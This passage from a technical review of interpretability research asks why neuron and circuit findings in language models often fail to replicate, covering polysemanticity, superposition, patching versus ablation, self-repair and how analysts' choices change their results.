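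Two studies tested fixed circuits on new wording, with mostly positive results. *RESCUE* (2026) looked for circuits that cause reasoning errors, then ablated the same circuits on rephrased questions without repeating the search. Accuracy improved in all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15.0 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 46.2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gains in Llama ranged from 18 to 66 points, so circuits that transfer can matter much more for some errors than for others. These results are more encouraging than those for reworded factual questions, where erasing the neurons found for one wording often left the model's answers to other wordings intact.

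*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested a circuit for subject-verb agreement on modified sentences. The circuit's sufficiency score was 83% on the original template and between 81% and 88% on most modified ones. The exception was adding an adverb between the sentence's second noun and the verb. The paper suggests that the last part of the circuit may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun phrase.

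## Does polysemanticity explain why findings fail to carry over?

When a finding about a neuron fails on new text, researchers often blame polysemanticity, meaning that a neuron that seemed to do one thing actually does several. This can explain why a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the text, and perhaps why some detectors fail in a new domain. It is a weaker explanation for why the neurons that matter for one example of a task mostly differ from those that matter for the next. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons in current models have fewer roles than researchers had thought. Even if that is right, claims about small sets of neurons can fail, because many neurons with clear roles may contribute to the same task.

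### The usual explanation, step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.
2. Any one set of texts contains only some of those things.
3. Researchers name a neuron, or assign it a role, from the texts they happened to use.
4. On other texts the neuron responds to something else, so the name or role no longer fits.

The first step has long been the common view. *NeuronScope* (2026) restates it and argues that a single description per neuron tends to be vague and to miss specific activation patterns. An essay, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. A low score can also mean GPT-4 explained the neuron poorly, so this figure does not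 show that the other 98% were polysemantic.

A second role could ruin a neuron's usefulness as a detector. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of a model's false trivia answers and 10% of its true ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.85, but is also active whenever the text cites a court case. On legal questions that all cite cases, it would be active for every answer, true or false, and its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

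Polysemanticity is a weaker explanation when causal claims fail to carry over. A neuron with a second role can still perform its first, so removing it should still affect new prompts of the original kind. If the neuron is polysemantic, removing it should also damage other behaviors, making the intervention less specific.

### One neuron, several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to show clearly that a neuron's label can depend on the dataset. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through BERT-base: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

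Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset. The Quora sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To check that they were not imagining the patterns, the researchers had two people examine each group of ten sentences without knowing whether it was ranked by the model or drawn at random. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons, compared with 14% of the random groups. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

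The same thing happened with random directions, which are random mixtures of all the neurons. Both people found a pattern in 82% of those groups. So the changing labels do not depend on anything special about neurons, and Bolukbasi and colleagues trace them to three causes:

- The four sources occupy different regions of the model's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from different regions in each source.
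- Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten most extreme ones often share a topic even if the direction itself has nothing to do with that topic.
- People see patterns readily. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single source, and for 1.9% in all four sources. The rate expected by chance is about 1.7% in one source and, if the sources were independent, less than one in ten million in all four. The stable relationships are therefore real, but fewer than one in ten of those found in any one source held in the other three.

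This is strong evidence against naming a neuron from its top examples in one dataset, but weaker evidence about the neurons in most localization claims. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one model, and their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in its final vector at a marker token placed before each sentence, rather than hidden units of an MLP block.

One response is to choose neurons whose effect on the output is already clear. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examined neurons linked to a particular next token, with prompts for each drawn from at least two parts of a large mixed corpus. The paper argues that these neurons should behave more consistently than most, but concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

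### Polysemanticity is not the same as superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to, and superposition is one explanation for it. A network in superposition represents more features (distinct properties of its input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1) when the text is about cats and (1, −1) when it is about cars. Both neurons respond to both topics, so both are polysemantic. But they represent only two features, so there is no superposition, and adding and subtracting the activations separates the features. The sum is 2 for cats and 0 for cars, while the difference is 0 for cats and 2 for cars.

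Now suppose the two neurons must represent three topics:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Ships | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These directions are 120 degrees apart. Measuring the activations along one topic's direction gives 1 for that topic and about −0.5 for either of the others. If only one topic is present at a time, the network can identify it by ignoring negative values. But no rotation of the two numbers will give each of the three topics its own neuron. This arrangement is called superposition, and it works best when few features are active at once.

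The essay on terminology describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The features may be separable but not lined up with the neurons. The network may represent them non-linearly, so that no single direction stands for a feature. Or it may store information in a compressed code that has no meaningful features. The essay doesn't demonstrate any of these in real models, and it says that superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity.

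A reply to the essay adds that the neuron may track one concept the researcher does not recognise. Someone who knows little thermodynamics might call a neuron polysemantic because it responds both to heat and to two gases mixing. The neuron could be tracking entropy, which rises in both cases.

The cause of polysemanticity affects how likely a finding is to replicate in another model. If a network packs unrelated features into one neuron because they rarely interfere, many packings would work about equally well, and a second training run could easily produce a different one. Two runs are more likely to group features in similar ways if the features share a neuron because they are related.

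### Are neurons clearer than they looked?

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. The main alternative had been learned features, like those in the rhyming experiments. Researchers usually extract these with a sparse autoencoder, which keeps only a few features active at once.

In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of these features. The task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of sentences for the search and 40 new pairs for testing. They set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

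faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the intact model − m with everything averaged)

Here m is again the margin in favour of the right answer. If m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 with only the circuit left intact, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit averaged and the rest of the model left intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

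About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both, matching the sparse autoencoder's features. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP block's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and replacing integrated gradients with RelP, the scoring method from the previous section, closed the remaining gap. The 768 numbers that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied also mix contributions from different neurons, which is another reason not to apply their result directly to MLP neurons.

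Arora and colleagues obtained supporting results in two Gemma 2 models, but they examined individual neurons most closely only in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their search returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. The functions therefore replicated across models, though choosing the 23 neurons by their descriptions made a match more likely.

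Cammarata made a much broader claim in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron in a gated MLP adds its output vector when its activation is positive and the reverse of that vector when its activation is negative. Cammarata calls these two signs the neuron's poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata had started the 2023 OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure above, and attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

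Cammarata rejects superposition as the main cause of polysemanticity and instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and later detects related ones too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations an analyst includes. For instance, a *Titanic* neuron also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, but the percentages come from a single model.

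In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP block into many small ones (experts) and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%.

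For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier parts of the model drove its activation and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
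- Activations simulated from the description recovered 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron, in the range where it is strongly active.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. The first uses random text, which is an easy comparison because even a vague description could separate text about Colorado from most other text. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. A small test set could easily miss that rare response. All these results come from one model.

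### Judging a neuron by what it adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, offers a way to reconcile these results with the older ones. It examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it, and finds that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

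Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it asks about a password-cracking tool, which is called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it adds the same word in both cases. An automated description based on its activations does not mention John.

The 1% is a share of sampled cases and does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of text. The John neuron would count as consistent by this measure, even though very different prompts activate it. The finding does not contradict Bolukbasi and colleagues, because a neuron's triggers can look unrelated from one dataset to the next while its contribution to the answer stays the same.

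A replication tests different things depending on whether the claim is about a neuron's effect or its trigger. New prompts about other Johns are a fair test of the claim that the neuron promotes "John", which may well pass. If the claim is that the neuron detects questions about the Bible, prompts about computer security will refute it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tries neurons out in safety work, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. This description separates the trigger from the effect, and a study can be right about one and wrong about the other.

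The contrast with older vision models suggests that architecture may matter too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata reports that another early vision model, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but that with later architectural improvements 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. If architecture does matter, a result about neurons in an old network may not apply to a new one, or vice versa.

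### Replies about scale and data

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported holds in other models. The study covered 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that every token uses the whole MLP block. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

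Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold, though, so the number in use still rose about twentyfold. The same happened in all four dense families:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
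| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually have lower loss, so the allowed 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. The counts also cover everything a model needs to predict a token, including grammar and topic, and a single behaviour could depend on far fewer neurons. Even so, a set of neurons described as "sparse" can number in the hundreds of thousands.

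The study also found that the original figure leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the rule that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective, so some of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from how the text is sorted. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Counting neurons also doesn't test whether each has a single function, and the group plans a separate labelling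 study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

A second objection returns to Bolukbasi and colleagues' point. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how interpretable a neuron looks depends on the choice of prompts and documents, and asks what the Goodfire results were based on. The post lists kinds of text that would be a harder test: patterns the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. It reports no experiments of its own, but a safety claim has to hold on these unusual kinds of text, and a high score on ordinary documents gives little assurance that it will.

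### Can a neuron with one clear role still fail to replicate?

In principle, findings can fail to carry over even without polysemanticity. In the invented French example from the first section, all 25 neurons have the same simple role, so nobody would call them polysemantic, yet two searches can return different sets of ten.

Shone and Dunlap's findings on facts in real models are consistent with this. They report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher could therefore describe each neuron correctly and still be wrong to say that a particular four or ten of them hold the fact.

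Even a neuron with a clear role may not matter when the wording changes. In Arora and colleagues' study, weakening or strengthening a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals. According to its automated description, the neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. If that description is accurate, a prompt that leads to the answer without "is" might hardly activate the neuron, and the model would have to rely on others. The claim that the model needs this neuron to name a capital would then fail on the new prompt, even though the neuron's role had not changed.

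Li and Subramani's results, described in the previous section, are also hard to explain by polysemanticity alone. If neurons with several unrelated functions were the main problem, the same neurons should recur across examples and tasks, and removing them should do widespread damage. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks roughly followed this pattern, but the neurons had low reuse and high specificity. That result would fit better with neurons that are interchangeable or that each handle a narrow part of the task.

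However, the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, which have close counterparts in other training runs, behave as neurons with a single role would, so polysemanticity may be one reason why other neurons lack counterparts. It cannot be the main reason, though, if Cammarata's estimate is even roughly right and also applies to models like GPT-2, because about 90% of neuron poles would then have one main role, while only 1% to 5% of neurons have a close match. Whether the estimate applies to GPT-2 is quite uncertain, because it comes from a much newer model and GPT-2's neurons may be less clear.

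A more direct test would take the neurons named in several localization claims, count each neuron's roles on varied text, and repeat the original experiments on new prompts and new training runs. If polysemanticity causes the failures, findings about neurons with one role should replicate much more often than findings about neurons with several. If redundancy is the cause, the number of roles should matter little, but removing a neuron together with its close substitutes should make a large difference.

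## Why do patching and ablation disagree about which parts matter?

Activation patching and ablation can lead to different conclusions about whether a neuron or component matters, even in one model on one set of prompts. This is partly because patching tests whether a part is sufficient for a behaviour, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. The two methods also measure different properties of a part's activation, and ablation can change what the rest of the network does. A claim based on one method may therefore fail under the other even if both experiments were done correctly.

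### Two neurons and a threshold

Patching experiments usually use a corrupted prompt, which is the original (clean) prompt altered so that the model gives a different answer. A part is sufficient if copying its activation from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the original answer, and necessary if ablating it in the clean run stops the model from giving that answer.

Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the score for "Dublin" on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one, and the model answers "Dublin" whenever the total exceeds a threshold.

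| Run | Total | Answer if the threshold is 2 | Answer if the threshold is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | Dublin | Dublin |
| Clean, one neuron ablated | 3 | Dublin | Something else |
| Corrupted | 0 | Something else | Something else |
| Corrupted, one neuron patched | 3 | Dublin | Something else |

With a threshold of 2, either neuron alone can produce the behaviour, so neither is necessary. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would report that neither matters. A researcher who patched only the first would report that it carries the behaviour, and would miss that the second works equally well.

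With a threshold of 4, both neurons are necessary and neither is sufficient. A researcher who patches only single neurons finds neither. One who ablates only the first neuron reports it as the location of the behaviour, although it can't produce the answer without the second.

Intervening on both neurons at once would correctly show whether they matter in both cases. But a single layer of Gemma 3 4B has about 52 million pairs of neurons, which is too many to test.

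### Contrast and level

In this example, both interventions change the total by 3. The results differ only because the clean and corrupted runs start at different distances from the threshold. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the two interventions can also change the score by different amounts.

The proof concerns an idealized network that adds up the contributions of several parts and bases its decision on the sum:

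score = base + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …

Here *a* is a part's activation, β is a fixed number for how strongly that part pushes the decision, and the base covers everything else. A positive score gives one answer and a negative score the other. The researcher takes a donor prompt with a positive score and a receiver prompt with a negative one, then intervenes on the receiver:

change from patching part i = βᵢ × (aᵢ on the donor − aᵢ on the receiver)

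change from ablating part i = −βᵢ × (aᵢ on the receiver)

The effect of patching a part depends on how much its activation differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is zero. If a neuron's activation is 5 on both prompts, patching it does nothing, but ablating it changes the score by 5β. If its activation is 5 on the donor prompt and 0 on the receiver, patching it changes the receiver's score by 5β, but ablating it on the receiver does nothing.

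Khemais also constructs cases in which patching any one part flips the answer but ablating it doesn't. The simplest has two parts, with β equal to 1 and a base of 0. Each part's activation is 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, so the receiver's score is −1. Patching one part raises the score to 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating one part raises it only to −0.5. Nothing in the network responded to the ablation, although an observer might conclude that the network had compensated for the loss.

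The proof is simple arithmetic, so it holds for any system with this additive structure. Real transformers depart from it because later parts take the outputs of earlier parts as input, so removing one part changes the activations of others. Khemais derives an exact formula for this interaction, but only for an attention head and the MLP block in the same layer. The formula gives the interaction's exact effect on the answer only if that layer feeds the output directly. The interaction is zero when the researcher ablates only the MLP block, and usually nonzero when they ablate the head.

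Small transformers trained on a synthetic lookup task showed the predicted disagreement. In one of them, patching a single MLP block restored a median of 104% of the score difference and flipped the answer 85% of the time, but ablating the same block still left 57% of the answers correct. The size of the interaction also correlated strongly with how well the idealized model predicted an ablation's result (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 combinations of parts). A cutoff that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed when Khemais tested it on all 39.

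In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on five versions of the "John gave a drink to" task. For each version, a search picked six components that together restored as much of the right answer as possible when patched. Khemais then ablated the same six. The effects of patching and ablation differed by 0.22 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the two prompts.

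The two methods disagree in a real model, but the theorem doesn't predict by how much. When Khemais ablated parts in several layers of the small transformers, the interaction across layers had a median size of 0.59, compared with 0.30 for the total interaction, because effects within and across layers often partly cancelled. The single-layer formula doesn't cover the cross-layer part, and no useful bound on it exists yet.

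Patching and ablation can also point to different parts of a model. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a model that predicts missing values in tables and has three attention heads in each of its 18 layers. On a simple arithmetic task, the best patches for heads 0, 1 and 2 restored similar amounts, between 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations. Ablating head 2 in layer 0 had about five times the effect of ablating any other head, while patching head 2 worked best in layer 6. The researchers describe this as one head that is most necessary at one depth and most restorable at another. But heads with the same number in different layers are separate parts with their own weights, so a localization claim would be about a different head depending on the method.

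### When other parts make up for the loss

Self-repair is the partial recovery of a behaviour after an ablation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described an early case in GPT-2 small. When the researchers ablated the heads that copy "Mary" to the output in the "John gave a drink to" task, other heads that do not normally copy the name took over. The researchers called these replacements "backup name movers". Someone who judged the original heads only by the damage from removing them would have underestimated their role.

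McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar for whole layers during factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Late MLP layers also tended to lower the score of the model's top prediction. Surprisingly, the compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

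In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They compared the resulting change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit.

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the model's prediction.

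Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than backup. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head increases the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

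In another mechanism, later neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier component adds. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7*x*, leaving a net contribution of 0.3*x*. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, and the model appears to have repaired the other 0.7*x*. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most important one made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

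But the neurons involved in repair change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A head's measured importance can therefore change between prompts because different neurons cancel its output, even if the head does the same thing each time.

Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still useful for finding circuits despite self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out after partial repair. Researchers are more likely to wrongly include or leave out components near the cut-off.

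### Repair or a standing counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model, not from a reaction to damage. In their account, some later parts counteract an important neuron in proportion to its signal. When an ablation weakens that signal, the opposition also weakens, which looks like a recovery.

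The researchers tested this on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claim it made about the subject. In every model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

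A normal ablation tests a neuron at only one altered value, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's activation in steps. They call its position on the scale a dose, λ:

λ = 2 × (value used − midpoint) / (normal value on this statement − value on its partner)

The midpoint is halfway between the two statements' values. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the partner. At each dose, the researchers measured how much various later parts supported the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

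support = own contribution + γ × λ

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose its own contribution is 1 and its γ is −3. In the intact model, where the dose λ is 1, its support is 1 − 3 = −2, so it pushes against the right verdict. When λ is 0, its support is +1. The part then looks like a backup, but it has followed the same rule at every dose. A true backup would stay at its usual level until the core's signal had fallen far enough, then switch on.

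Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these counteracted the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 well, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.65 to 0.91 across models. Slopes also tended to be larger for parts whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output vector (rank correlation 0.73), which supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation. Changes in the stream's overall size explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked.

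In GPT-2 small, on the "John gave a drink to" task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This suggests that some of the best-known examples of backup occur because an existing opposition is released, though the other three heads may work differently.

The experiments are strong evidence that standing counterweights exist, but weaker evidence that they explain self-repair in general. The two test doses lay between the fitted ones, so a slightly curved line might have predicted them too. The straight line also stopped fitting once the core's signal was more than fully reversed. The researchers chose the 81 directions for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common among other parts. The evidence from the four chat models all comes from one task with a one-word answer.

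If the account is right, an ablation still correctly measures the effect of a developer removing a neuron, because the components that normally offset the neuron will also do so less after the removal. But it gives a poor estimate of how much the neuron contributes while the model is running normally.

### Zero, the average or a value from another prompt

The dose scale also shows why different kinds of ablation can disagree. Take a neuron whose activation is 10 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, and compare it with the same neuron on another pair, where the values are 10 and 8. Suppose its average over the whole dataset is 7, and that an unrelated prompt happens to give it a value of 5. The doses for the true statements are:

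| Type of ablation | New value | Dose for the 10 and 4 pair | Dose for the 10 and 8 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.3 | −9 |
| Mean | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| Resample (a value from another prompt) | 5 | −0.7 | −4 |

Removing the neuron's signal should give a dose of 0, but only one of the six doses is 0. Most of the others more than reverse the signal, and the dose is larger when the neuron barely distinguishes the two statements. In the first pair, zeroing the neuron reverses the signal on the true statement but strengthens it on the false one, where the dose is +2.3. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation on a balanced dataset is close to neutral on average, but not for every pair.

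All three types of ablation can also create activations that the model would never produce on real text. Zero may be far from a part's normal range, and zeroing removes what the part contributes to every prompt as well as its information about this one. Zeroing is less of a problem for a neuron that is often inactive. Mean ablation keeps the usual contribution, but a neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, a value it never takes. Resampling uses a real value from another prompt, which may not fit the current one. It can bring in unrelated information, and the result depends on which prompt the researcher draws.

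Rushing and Nanda compared zero, mean and resample ablation on one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shrank the residual stream on 100% of these tokens, so normalization amplified everything else in the stream. Mean ablation did the same on 98.75% of them and resampling on 90.66%. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping to raise it. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed while ablating. Either would reduce this distortion, but the model could still end up with a combination of activations that no real prompt produces.

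### A circuit that scores both 1.00 and 0.24

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report a large disagreement for one circuit. They searched Llama-3.2-1B for neurons and attention-head channels involved in the "John gave a drink to" task, using EAP-IG, one of the scoring methods Li and Subramani compared. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness with Arora and colleagues' formula, but used the margin on the corrupted prompt as the baseline. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves all of the model's preference for the right name, and 0 means the margin is no better than on the corrupted prompt.

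The circuit scored 1.00 when the activations outside it came from the corrupted prompt, and 0.24 when they were set to zero. Both tests leave the circuit intact, so both measure sufficiency, and they differ only in what replaces the activations outside it.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because patching detects only parts whose activations differ between prompts. EAP-IG scores a part by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the part's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. A part that is equally active on both scores zero, however much the model relies on it, so the search can leave it out of the circuit. Patching in activations from the corrupted prompt leaves such a part unchanged, whereas zeroing removes it. The circuit may therefore contain what the model needs to choose between the two names, but not everything it needs to produce a name at all.

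A simpler version of the search gave a circuit that scored 0.89 in the first test and −0.35 in the second. When run in isolation, this circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Both circuits contained 70% of the units, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a small set of neurons produces the behaviour.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks in six models, again keeping 70% of the parts:

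| Model | Rest of the model set to corrupted-prompt values | Rest of the model set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A researcher who used only the first test would conclude that the method worked about equally well in all six models, but one who used only the second would conclude that it succeeded in Phi-2 and mostly failed in Gemma-2-2B. Seth and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changing the type of ablation reversed the ranking of search methods.

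In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the researchers looked for a circuit that makes the model answer "No" to harmful requests and "Yes" to harmless ones. When they set the rest of the model to its values on a harmless request, the circuit preserved 85% of the difference between the two kinds of request. When they set the rest to zero, the model favoured answering "Yes" to harmful requests, so the circuit distinguished the two kinds of request but could not produce a refusal on its own.

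## Do two analysts studying the same model reach the same finding?

Two analysts looking for circuits in the same model often reach different findings. They can name different parts for the same behaviour because they set up the search differently. In some cases, several sets of parts fit the evidence equally well, so even careful analysts could disagree. Attempts to rerun whole studies have found many faults in code and reporting. Nobody appears to have measured how often localization claims replicate in a representative sample.

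### One behaviour analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much an analyst's choices matter by trying thousands of combinations of them. The study used GPT-2 small and the "John gave a drink to" task. Each analysis searched for a circuit made of edges (connections between components) and combined seven choices:

- how to score the edges
- how to ablate them
- how to corrupt the prompts
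- how to measure a circuit's quality
- how strict a threshold to set
- which of two prompt formats to use
- which of five random samples of prompts to use

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. The plan covered 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, so the results come from the other 7,561.

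A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then calculated how often two analyses produced different statements:

flip rate = 1 − (pairs of analyses with the same statement / all pairs)

Suppose that of ten analyses, five point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. Of the 45 possible pairs, 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree and the other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

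The flip rate was 73.2%, and with nine possible statements it could not have been much higher than 89%. The most common statement, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in late layers.

Mahale calls these two statements contradictory. They may describe the same ranking of edges cut off at different points, if the few strongest edges are in late layers and a longer list includes many early ones. Circuit sizes ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, almost a third of the model's 32,491. All 2,067 of the largest circuits led to the same statement, which must have been the first.

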